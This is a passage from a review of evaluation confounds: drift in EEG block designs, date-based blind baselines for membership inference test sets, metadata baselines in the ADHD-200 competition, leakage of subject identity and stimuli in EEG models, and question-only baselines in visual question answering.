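The two sides agree that drift can raise accuracy in a block design and that it did so in the 2017 study. They disagree about how much of the remaining accuracy, up to about 50%, comes from the objects shown. The reply's figures show that the answer depends on the frequencies used, the network and how individuals are treated. The table gives accuracies on data filtered to 14–70 Hz (14–71 Hz for the Purdue recordings).

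| Recordings | Network and analysis | Blocks, true classes | Random order, block labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palazzo and colleagues | Purdue convolutional network, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | Purdue convolutional network, people pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | EEG-ChannelNet, people pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Purdue convolutional network, each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |

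The inflation is therefore below 10 points only in the frequency ranges that the reply uses for its main test. In the range considered here, it is 13 points with pooled data and 17 points for separate individuals. Both figures are still far lower than in the Purdue recordings, so session length, breaks or equipment may well matter.

To support their explanation, Palazzo and colleagues point out that the same convolutional network did better on longer sessions. It exceeded chance by 4.4 points in four-minute sessions, 17.1 in 11-minute ones, 50.3 in 23-minute ones and 61.9 in 28-minute ones. A fair test would change only the length, but the shortest sessions used blank screens, the longest used films, and the two longest recordings came from a different laboratory.

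The argument about fast activity is also incomplete. A filter removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of fast activity can change slowly too, for example if a muscle gradually tenses. The Purdue network predicted arbitrary block labels from data without any frequencies below 14 Hz, so filtering doesn't guarantee that all information about recording time is gone. The blank-screen test can also miss drift, because a person's EEG changes when the pictures stop. A classifier that relied on drift during the pictures may fail on the blank screens because that EEG is unlike anything in its training data.

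Pooling data across people doesn't reliably help either. Palazzo and colleagues deliberately filtered their block-design data in the wrong direction to create a strong artificial pattern over time. Pooling then cut the Purdue network's accuracy from 66.8% to 8.7%, as they predicted, but it raised the accuracy of EEG-ChannelNet, the network behind their best result, from 80.3% to 91.6%. A flexible network may be able to recognise each person and learn that person's drift. Palazzo and colleagues cite work that identifies individuals from EEG with 95 to 100% accuracy.

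Their objections to the random-order experiments apply more strongly to the first Purdue recordings than to the later, larger recording by Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues left a blank second after each picture, which gives the response time to fade. They also averaged the EEG from two electrodes at the back of the head and found a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so the man was looking at the screen. But each run still lasted 20 minutes, and nothing required him to think about what kind of object he saw.

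The original recordings can't resolve the dispute, because each person saw each class in only one block. An experiment that could resolve it would use short sessions with breaks, as Palazzo and colleagues recommend, and show each class in several blocks in different orders. Researchers would then train and test on different blocks. High accuracy would show that a classifier can identify object classes from block-design recordings without relying on recording time. The different-order comparison by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it used one person and long recordings. Until someone runs such an experiment, the 48.8% is as ambiguous as the 82.9%, because time alone could produce either.

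### Handwriting and the alphabet

*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in two earlier studies that tried to identify from EEG which letter a person was writing or imagining. Both studies recorded all the examples of each letter together.

Their evidence comes from one of these data sets, where the errors were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g. A decoder that responds to hand movements should instead confuse letters with similar shapes. If the researchers recorded the letters in alphabetical order, neighbours were also close together in time, and a classifier that relies on recording time would tend to confuse them. The evidence is indirect, because Ravishankar and colleagues infer the recording order and judge the pattern by eye. Some neighbours, such as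 m and n, also look alike. A stronger test would compare the number of errors with both the time between two letters and the similarity of their shapes.

Ravishankar and colleagues found a related problem in a study that reported 94% accuracy in decoding the ten characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" from EEG. People wrote each character in its own box on a tablet, so their eyes moved to a different place for each one. They reached 85.6% accuracy using only the component of the EEG that reflects horizontal eye movements. They also trained a decoder on the letter L from the first word only, and it could not recognise the L in the second word, which was written with the same hand movement but in a different position.

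For their own data set, they recorded over 8,500 trials from four people writing or imagining L, V, O and W. Each block of four trials contained all four letters in a varying order, and no letter appeared twice in a row. They also kept the trials in order when dividing them into folds, so that training and test trials came from separate stretches of time. The best network averaged 41.3% on written letters, against 25% for guessing. Many earlier scores were much higher, though for different letters and tasks, but this one is much harder to explain by when the trials were recorded. The rule against repeats still leaves a small clue, because anyone who knew the previous letter could guess the next one correctly a third of the time.

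### Telling what a model was trained on

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular item, such as a news article or a book, was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to look for copyrighted works, private information or leaked test questions. Methods for this task, called attacks, query the model and check for signs that it was trained on the item, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a text.

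To test a membership inference attack, researchers need items that were in the training data (members) and items that were not (non-members). The developers of many large models disclose neither the training data nor a matching set of held-out items. Researchers have therefore often taken members from sources the model probably used and non-members from material published after it was trained. The two classes then come from different times, as in an EEG block design.

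The signal here is the model's behaviour, so the obvious control is a classifier that sees the text but never queries the model. On a sound test set, it should do no better than chance. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such controls for eight published test sets. They call them blind because they ignore the model, not because they lack an image.

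### The date rule

The simplest control uses dates. WikiMIA, one of the eight sets, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues extracted every date in a passage and labelled the passage a member if the latest date was before 2023. The rule works because people rarely mention specific future dates, although it fails on a new text that mentions only old dates. It correctly identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly labelling 5% of the non-members as members. The best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2% at the same false positive rate.

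The baseline for scientific papers used the years in their citations. One test set compared all the papers in a training collection with papers from March 2023, just after the collection ended. Labelling a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of the members with no false alarms. The best published attack identified 5.9% at a 1% false alarm rate.

Das and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the words in each text, or searched for rare words and characters that appeared mainly in members. They tested these methods on texts held out from training. The table gives their best control for each set. "Caught at 1%" is the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

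| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Control without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
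| Gutenberg | Caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are tiny. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild the last two arXiv sets and the Gutenberg set from descriptions because the originals were not public. On BookMIA, the control's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below that of the best attack, when no author appeared in both its training and test texts. The word classifiers also had an advantage over attacks that only set a threshold on a model's confidence, because they learned from labelled members and non-members. But a control that scores well above chance shows that a test set is flawed, even if an attack scores higher.

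Their success doesn't prove that the published attacks relied on dates, but some evidence suggests they did. Das and colleagues report that the work that introduced the Temporal Wiki and Temporal arXiv sets had found that attacks score better as the time gap between members and non-members grows.

### When matching the dates isn't enough

Researchers built several of these test sets while trying to fix this problem. One team compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The two months could still be told apart, because March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label that authors put on submissions to a conference with a March deadline. The control scores low on this set (2.7%, where chance is 1%), but the best attack also scores low.

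In the Gutenberg set, researchers matched members and non-members by publication date but not by the date they went online. All the books were first published between 1850 and 1910. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added the members before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In between, it changed the format of the notice at the start of each book. For example, links that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". A control that saw only the first 1,000 characters caught 55.1% of the members at a 1% false alarm rate. With the notices removed, it still caught 16.6% from the text of the books.

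Differences other than time cause the same problem. LAION-MI tests models trained on captioned images. Its makers machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, while the members' captions were mostly English already. They then selected non-members that were hard to distinguish from members on average. But a few members' captions contained characters that the translation software never or rarely produced, such as a special kind of space, and these were enough to identify some members with confidence.

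### Drawing both groups from one pool

Das and colleagues recommend drawing members and non-members at random from the same pool before training, rather than matching the groups afterwards. Dates, topics and formats then have the same distribution in both groups, apart from chance differences, so a control that ignores the model has no systematic difference to learn from. Showing pictures in random order serves the same purpose in EEG experiments.

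The Pile, a large public collection of text, makes this possible because it has an official test set. Several later evaluations therefore use models trained on the Pile, such as the Pythia family, and take members from its training set and non-members from its test set. DataComp, for images with captions, and DataComp-LM, for text, offer larger alternatives. Both drew smaller pools at random from a huge collection and trained models on them, so the rest of the collection can supply the non-members. Most of these models were trained on a filtered version of their pool, which could create a new difference between members and non-members. Researchers can avoid this by applying the same filter to the non-members.

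These evaluations can show whether an attack works on models with known training data. They can't fairly test an attack on a model whose developers disclose neither its training data nor a random held-out set, and those are often the models people most want to investigate. For these models, Das and colleagues advise comparing any attack with strong controls that never query the model.

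## Labels tied to a person or a stimulus: ADHD diagnosis and EEG

A label can also be tied to the person recorded or to the picture they were looking at. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, can be related to the person's age and sex and to the clinic that recruited them. In a 2011 competition to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans, a classifier that used only details like these outscored every team that used the scans.

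### Diagnosing ADHD without the scan

In the ADHD-200 Global Competition, teams had to classify children and young adults as healthy controls or as having combined or inattentive ADHD. Eight sites supplied the data. Each participant had a structural scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, and a resting-state fMRI scan, which tracks changes in blood flow related to brain activity while the person lies quietly. Teams trained their classifiers on 776 participants and predicted the diagnoses of another 197.

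Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, describe the University of Alberta's entry, a logistic classifier that used each participant's site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores, but no scan. Its accuracy was 62.52%, the highest of the 21 teams. The organisers disqualified it for not using the scans and gave first place to Johns Hopkins University, which had scored 60.51%, a difference of about four participants. The winners, Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues (2011), warned in *Guest Post* against reading much into such rankings, because they depend partly on luck.

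The majority baseline is a better yardstick than random guessing. The organisers later released the diagnoses of 171 test participants, and 94 of these were controls, so always answering "control" scores 55.0%. The organisers' press release, the Child Mind Institute's *Johns Hopkins Team Wins 'ADHD-200 Global Competition'* (2011), put random guessing at 33% or 38.75% and reported that all teams but one had beaten it. The average score was 49.52%. The fourth-placed team scored 54.87%, according to a member quoted in Yarkoni's *more on the ADHD-200 competition results* (2011). If the other 26 participants had a similar mix of diagnoses, the average entry did worse than always answering "control", and the fourth-placed team did no better. Even the Hopkins classifier came close to always answering "control", since it recognised 94% of the controls but only 21% of the ADHD cases.

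Brown and colleagues, the Alberta team, had started with the scans and included a classifier without them as a control. They tried dozens of combinations of fMRI features and classifiers, using 10-fold cross-validation on the 668 training participants with good-quality scans. The table gives the best result for each kind of input.

| Input | ADHD or control | Three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "control") | 64.2% | 64.2% |
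| Personal data | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| fMRI, general features | 70.7% | 64.7% |
| fMRI, regions that differed between groups | 69.5% | 66.0% |

Picking the best of many methods makes all these scores somewhat optimistic. On the 171 test participants, classifiers using the personal data scored 69.0% on the two-way task and 63.7% on the three-way task. The best two-way fMRI result was significantly above the majority baseline, so the scans contained some information about diagnosis, but it was difficult to find patterns that held for new people. With one set of 200 fMRI features, several classifiers labelled every training participant correctly, but none beat the majority baseline on other participants.

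### How much the site gives away

The Alberta team used only age, sex, handedness and IQ, according to the organisers' results page as quoted in *brain based prediction of adhd now with 100 fewer brains* (Yarkoni, 2011). That list omits site, which Brown and colleagues include among their inputs. The omission matters because the sites recruited very different mixes of people. The table converts the percentages in Brown and colleagues' paper to counts.

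| Site | ADHD in training set | ADHD in test set |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | 97 of 188 (52%) | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Oregon | 28 of 64 (44%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| NeuroIMAGE | 16 of 38 (42%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Peking University | 78 of 194 (40%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 20 of 78 (26%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Pittsburgh | 0 of 66 (0%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Washington University | 0 of 40 (0%) | no participants |

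In the training set, Pittsburgh and Washington University supplied 106 controls and nobody with ADHD. A classifier that recognised either site could predict "control" and always be right. In the test set, that prediction would be wrong for four of Pittsburgh's nine participants.

Ranking the training participants by the ADHD rate at their site gives an AUROC of 0.69. The same ranking gives 0.57 on the test participants, because the rates had changed. Measured by accuracy, however, site helps more on the test set than in training. The best site-only rule for the two-way task is to answer "ADHD" for New York University and "control" for everyone else. In training it scores 65.1%, compared with a majority baseline of 64.2%. On the test set it gets 111 of 171 right, or 64.9%, which is closer to the score with all the personal data (69.0%) than to the majority baseline (55.0%).

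This success is partly luck. New York University had 97 training participants with ADHD and 91 without, so a slightly different sample would have reversed the rule. On the three-way task, "control" is the most common label at every site, so site alone does not improve accuracy.

### Clinical information and recruitment artifacts

Caffo and colleagues described site as biologically valueless but a key determinant of performance. Site is a proxy for the scanner, the IQ test and each research group's inclusion criteria. The ADHD rate at a site depends on whom the researchers recruited, so it can change with the next group of participants, as it did in Oregon. Knowing the site also doesn't help a model predict diagnoses at a clinic that supplied no training data.

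The organisers' figures are consistent with some reliance on site. The teams averaged 54.09% on participants from sites in the training set and 40.24% on those from elsewhere. But the second group was 26 participants from a single site, Brown University, whose scanner or mix of diagnoses may also have made the task harder.

Sex is a different kind of predictor, one that a doctor at a new clinic could reasonably take into account. Bohland, Saperstein and colleagues (2012), in *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, cite 2007 figures for the United States, where parents reported an ADHD diagnosis for 13.2% of boys and 5.6% of girls. In the competition's quality-filtered training set, 46% of the boys and 20% of the girls had ADHD. These rates are higher because the researchers deliberately recruited patients, but in both cases ADHD is more than twice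 as common among boys.

Some metadata can reflect both ADHD and how the data were collected. Earlier studies had found lower average IQ in people with ADHD, so IQ may carry real clinical information. But the controls in the training set averaged about 114 on full-scale IQ, well above the 100 that IQ tests are designed to average, so the way the sites recruited controls may have widened the gap. The sites also used different IQ tests, and NeuroIMAGE supplied no scores for its training participants, so a missing score can reveal the site. Scan quality may also be linked to ADHD, because Caffo and colleagues suggest that people with ADHD may move more in the scanner. Poor quality would then be a consequence of ADHD and might predict it in other datasets too, without revealing anything about the brain.

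Age and sex are fair inputs for a diagnostic tool, but they are confounds, like site, when the claim is that a classifier has found signs of ADHD in the brain. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, quoted by Yarkoni, suggested that successful imaging classifiers might have relied on brain features related to age, sex and IQ rather than to the disorder.

### What a scan adds

Sanjay Srivastava, also quoted by Yarkoni, proposed testing for "incremental validity", which means the gain from adding the scan to what is already known. To separate this gain from the effect of recruitment, researchers can train three classifiers on the same participants:

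1. One gets age, sex and other clinical facts that should remain informative at a new clinic.
2. One gets those facts plus site, scan quality and other traces of how the researchers collected the data.
3. One gets all of that plus the scan.

The gain from the first model to the second shows how much traces of data collection can contribute to a benchmark score. The gain from the second to the third estimates what the scan adds beyond both kinds of predictor. Researchers should also repeat the comparison on sites left out of training, because a gain that depends on the mix of sites will probably disappear at new ones.

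If adding scans to the metadata doesn't improve accuracy, the result is harder to interpret than if it does. Caffo and colleagues point out that most of the numbers in a scan have nothing to do with ADHD, so adding them all can lower accuracy even if a few are useful. One remedy is to train a separate classifier on the scans and add only its prediction to the metadata. Each training participant's prediction has to come from a model that was not trained on that person, or the scans will look more reliable than they are.

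Bohland and colleagues, who finished fifth in the competition, used a design close to this one. On the two-way task, they compared classifiers that used 14 non-imaging features, including site and whether IQ scores were missing, with classifiers that used thousands of measures of brain anatomy and networks of related activity. The table gives AUROC.

| Input | Cross-validation | Test set |
|---|---|---|
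| Non-imaging features | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Anatomy | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Networks | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Anatomy and networks | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Everything | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In cross-validation, the scans added nothing to the non-imaging features. On the test set they added 0.06, mainly because the score from non-imaging features alone was much lower than in cross-validation. The changing mix of diagnoses at each site may explain part of that drop, since Bohland and colleagues had balanced the cross-validation folds by site and diagnosis.

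The gain is encouraging, but with 168 test participants, each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The gain also depended on training separate classifiers for boys and girls. A single classifier for both, using all the features, scored only 0.70 on the test set. Because the classifiers were separate, even the "scan-only" scores made some use of each participant's sex.

Later imaging work did not clearly beat the baseline on the official test set. In *Kernel Principal Component Analysis for dimensionality reduction in fMRI-based diagnosis of ADHD*, the personal data alone scored 71.35% on the two-way task. Three methods using only fMRI scored between 53% and 60%, and adding the personal data to them did no better than the personal data alone. Ghiassian, Greiner and colleagues (2016), in *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data*, scored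 69.0% with personal data on the same 171 people. Adding structural scans raised this to 69.6%, which is one more correct diagnosis, and adding fMRI lowered it to 64.3%. They present 69.6% as the best result on essentially the whole data set, although the earlier paper reached 71.35% without scans.

Two of their other results are more favourable to imaging. When they balanced the ADHD data for sex, age and IQ, classifiers using scans still scored between 60.9% and 63.3%, against 50% for guessing. Those three variables therefore don't fully explain the classifiers' accuracy, although site might, since the researchers don't list it among the balanced variables. On a separate autism data set, adding fMRI to the personal data raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.0%, or about 12 more correct diagnoses among 222 people.

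More recent scores can be hard to compare with the 2011 baseline when a study changes the data split. *A Brain-to-Population Graph Learning Framework for Diagnosing Brain Disorders* (2025), for instance, adds the competition's labelled test data to the rest of the data set. Such a study needs a new metadata-only baseline on its own split.

ADHD may still leave a trace in the brain. Brown and colleagues found significant average differences between the fMRI scans of patients and controls, but the two groups overlapped too much for these differences to identify individuals. Caffo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial. If symptoms disappear in 8 of 50 people on the drug and 1 of 50 on a placebo, the drug probably works, but the most accurate prediction for every patient, treated or not, is still that the symptoms will remain.

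### Subject identity in EEG models

No ADHD-200 participant was in both the training set and the test set. EEG data sets often contain several recordings of each person, and a split that puts the same person in both sets can reward a classifier for recognising people. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, looked for this problem in three foundation models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. Researchers train such networks on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, then adapt them to particular tasks.

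One of Lin and colleagues' four data sets has 70 recordings from 17 people, labelled by how stressed each person reported being. Fourteen of the 17 have the same label in all their recordings, so a person's identity nearly always determines the label. An earlier study that allowed the same people in training and test reported a balanced accuracy of 0.905 for the best of four random splits and 0.67 for the worst. When Lin and colleagues kept all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, the three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, which is no better than chance. They did not tune the models for each data set, so the split may not account for the whole drop, but five other classifiers also scored close to chance.

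The table gives balanced accuracy on new people for all four data sets. The simple classifier is a logistic regression on standard measures of EEG rhythms. Each range covers the three foundation models. The first range is for training only a final classifier on their features, and the second is for retraining the whole network (fine-tuning).

| Task | People | Simple classifier | Original features | After fine-tuning |
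|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | 0.85 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | 0.59 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.48–0.55 |
| High or low stress | 17 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.49 |

Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the person from the models' features. Its balanced accuracy was between 59% and 99.5%, compared with at most 6% for guessing. Fine-tuning then increased the share of the features' variation that was associated with the person by 10 to 63 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and data set. The share associated with the label rose consistently only for arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, the two tasks for which earlier research had established an EEG marker.

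They also removed from the features every direction that a linear classifier could use to tell people apart. This raised the arithmetic scores by 6 to 12 percentage points and brought LaBraM to 0.875, above the simple classifier. The method works here because everyone was recorded both at rest and doing arithmetic, so removing the differences between people leaves the difference between the two states. The removal was incomplete, because a small neural network could still identify the person from REVE's features 56% of the time in the sleep data.

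The same method can't help with Alzheimer's disease, because each person has only one diagnosis, so removing what distinguishes people also removes the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that testing on new people is necessary but not sufficient. The patients in a small sample may share some stable trait unrelated to the disease, and a model could use that trait to classify new people from the same sample.

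The argument is sound, but their experiments don't show that such a trait has inflated a score on new people. Features can identify a person even if the model doesn't use that information to predict the label, and on the stress data, testing on new people was enough to bring the scores down to chance. A baseline using age and sex would be a simple first check on the Alzheimer's result.

### The repeated-stimulus confound

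A classifier can also recognise the picture a person saw. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, studied a Stanford data set in which ten people viewed 72 pictures from six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Each person saw every picture 72 times. The pictures appeared in random order, which avoids the block-design problem. But a random split of the recordings puts responses to the same picture in both the training and test sets, and 18 of the 19 papers that Kilgallen and colleagues found using the data appear to have this overlap.

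Under such a split, a metadata-only baseline given the picture's number would score 100%, because every number appears in training with its category. To measure how much EEG classifiers gain from this shortcut, Kilgallen and colleagues tested each model on new responses to pictures from its training set and, separately, on responses to pictures that were not in that set.

They then repeated the experiment with meaningless labels. They sorted the pictures into 12 "pseudocategories" of six, taking one picture from each real category. A model can't learn a general rule for such groups, so it can only succeed by recognising individual pictures. The table shows accuracy for four of the 14 models.

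| Model | Real categories, familiar pictures | Real categories, new pictures | Pseudocategories, familiar pictures | Pseudocategories, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| LDA (used in the original study) | 39.8% | 35.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| EEGNet | 49.2% | 42.9% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| EEGCT-Slim | 50.2% | 42.8% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| ADCNN | 51.3% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |

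Thirteen of the 14 models identified the pseudocategories significantly better than chance with familiar pictures, but none did with new pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues note that the same flawed procedure, applied to photographs of faces, might appear to show that people can sense a stranger's astrological sign.

For the real categories, familiar pictures raised the accuracy of the eight models from affected papers by 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The inflation was larger for higher-scoring models and accounted for about a quarter of each apparent improvement. It also varied by category, from about 2 points for human faces to nearly 8 for artificial objects, which distorted comparisons of how hard the categories are to decode.

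Kilgallen and colleagues' own figures don't support their further conclusion that all the later papers' advances over the original study appear to vanish once the confound is gone. On new pictures, the later models still scored between 39.8% and 43.3%, compared with 35.4% for the original study's classifier. All of these scores are far above the 16.7% expected from guessing, so the recordings do contain category information that carries over to new pictures.

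The remedy is to keep all responses to a picture together, in either the training set or the test set. Kilgallen and colleagues recommend holding out one picture from each category at a time, so that a model trains on 11 of the 12 pictures per category and each picture is used for testing once. Because they trained and tested each model on the same person, their corrected scores measure performance on new pictures but not on new people. Measuring performance on both would require holding out people and pictures together.

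## Questions about images answered without the image

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about an image. Blind baselines, which get the question but not the image, often do well, whereas a classifier that recognises a person or a picture from EEG has to use the recording.

### The first data sets

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015) tested neural networks on DAQUAR, an early set of questions about images. The best network given only the questions answered 17.15% correctly, compared with 19.43% for the best network given the images too. People who answered without the images got 7.86%. They could use only common sense and general knowledge, so the network had probably also learned patterns from the training questions, such as which answers were common in DAQUAR.

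In the same year, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) presented a much larger set, with about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave it. Online workers wrote the questions, with instructions to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to write only questions that require the image.

The questions still contained clues to their answers, partly because the workers were looking at the photograph as they wrote. People seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "yes" was correct for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". "Tennis" was the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the answer to 39% of those beginning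 "How many".

A network given only the questions, without the images, scored 48.2%. Always answering "yes", the most common answer, scored 27.4%, and the best model given both questions and images scored 60.4%. The question-only network therefore achieved 63% of the best model's improvement over always answering "yes".

### Two images for each question

Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this in a second version, VQA v2, by balancing the answers to each question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would still have let a model predict the answer from a question's opening words. They showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that ignores the images has to give the same answer for both photographs, so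 it gets at least one wrong.

The table shows accuracy on the original and balanced questions. The third row gives results after training on a balanced set about the same size as the original, and the last row gives results after training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large.

| Trained on | Tested on | Always "yes" | Question only | Similar network with image | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
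| Original | Original | 27.4% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 24.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 24.0% | 41.5% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, full | Balanced | 24.0% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 59.1% |

Goyal and colleagues conclude from the lower scores in the second row that existing models had exploited clues in the questions. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the new photographs closely resemble the old ones and may be harder to tell apart. The third row is stronger evidence, because retraining on balanced data improved all three full-input models by 1.6 to 1.9 points but left the question-only network's score unchanged. The full-input models had apparently learned to use the images more when the questions contained fewer clues.

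Even so, the question-only network achieved 54% of the best model's gain on the balanced data. One reason is that a blind model can answer every question correctly for one of its two photographs. Another is that workers could not find a second photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original. If only the most common answer counted as correct, a rule that gave the best single answer to each question could still score roughly 60%.

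A stricter score gives credit only if a model gets both images in a pair right, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the image scores zero. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores 600 pairs of plots this way. Both plots in a pair come with the same question about a named point, but the point's position differs. Two recent models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-9B, scored exactly zero without the images.

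### Guessing, knowledge and regularities

A model that isn't shown the image can still answer correctly by guessing, by using world knowledge or by learning patterns specific to the benchmark. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

World knowledge includes facts and common sense that a model learned from its general training text. Brown and colleagues give the example of a question about a refrigerator's height, which a model can answer from the usual dimensions of refrigerators. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. Anyone who knows the capital can ignore the map. Another question asks which object in a photograph has a green blanket on its back: a bicycle, a car, a horse or a building. Answering it takes almost no knowledge, because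 only the horse could plausibly have a blanket on its back.

Benchmark-specific regularities come from how the makers chose or generated the questions. VSI-Bench, which covers the layout of rooms shown on video, and CV-Bench, which covers objects in images, both use questions generated from templates. In VSI-Bench, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 that mentioned one. General knowledge would not reveal these patterns, but a model can learn them from other questions made in the same way.

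Some questions can be answered from either general knowledge or regularities in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, the longest side of a dishwasher averages 90 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 3, while ceiling lights average 72 with a standard deviation of 56. A model can guess a dishwasher's size well because it has seen other VSI-Bench questions or because it knows how large dishwashers are.

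Lucky guesses can also be hard to distinguish from knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had five people answer each of 3,000 questions from the text and options alone, and counted the text as sufficient if at least three were right. One such question, accompanied by a food web diagram, asks whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of phytoplankton. With only two options, five people guessing at random would produce a correct majority half the time.

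### Subtracting the guesses

Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, with and without images. The table compares the raw ratio (accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them) to the chance-corrected share described earlier.

| Benchmark (multiple choice) | With images | Blind | Guessing | Raw ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
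| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Without the images, the model beat guessing by 13.4 points on MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams, but by only 3.2 points on BLINK, which tests visual perception. It still kept a similar share of its accuracy on both, because many BLINK questions have few options and guessing alone scores 37.7%. The effect of guessing is clearest on MMVP, where every question has two options. The model kept 76% of its accuracy there without the images but did no better than guessing.

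The corrected figure for BLINK is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45, because the model scored only 11.6 points above guessing even with the images. Corrected figures also depend on the assumed chance level. On HallusionBench, the model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. The share of its above-chance score that remained without images is 0.79 if chance is set at zero, but −0.26 if the questions are treated as yes-or-no and chance is set at 50%. Ye and colleagues report both values.

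### Training on the test set

Subtracting chance removes the effect of guessing but leaves knowledge and regularities mixed together. Brown and colleagues proposed a way to separate them in November 2025. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a blind model on the benchmark's own test questions:

1. Remove the images and keep the questions, with any answer options.
2. Fine-tune and test a language model on the questions and correct answers by five-fold cross-validation.
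3. Record each question's held-out score as its bias score. For multiple choice, this is the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a numerical answer, it is a mark for how close the model came.
4. Average the bias scores and subtract the average score of the same model before fine-tuning. The difference estimates what the model learned from the other test questions, as opposed to what it already knew.
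5. Inspect the questions with high bias scores, and decide whether to rewrite them, vary their answers, keep them or remove them. After removing a batch, run the test again, because removals can make other answers predictable.

Brown and colleagues train on the test set because most benchmarks of this kind have no training set. A model trained on separate questions could also miss quirks specific to the test questions. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, using the small language model Qwen2-7B.

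A faster version trains a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training folds. Researchers can check that no answers have leaked into the features by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should leave its features unchanged. On questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, and it relied almost entirely on the average-size feature.

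### Regularities in VSI-Bench, knowledge in MMMU

The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, which never saw an image, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o tested without images. The last column is the share of multiple-choice questions GPT-4o answered correctly, and it is not directly comparable with the other scores. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
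|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0% |
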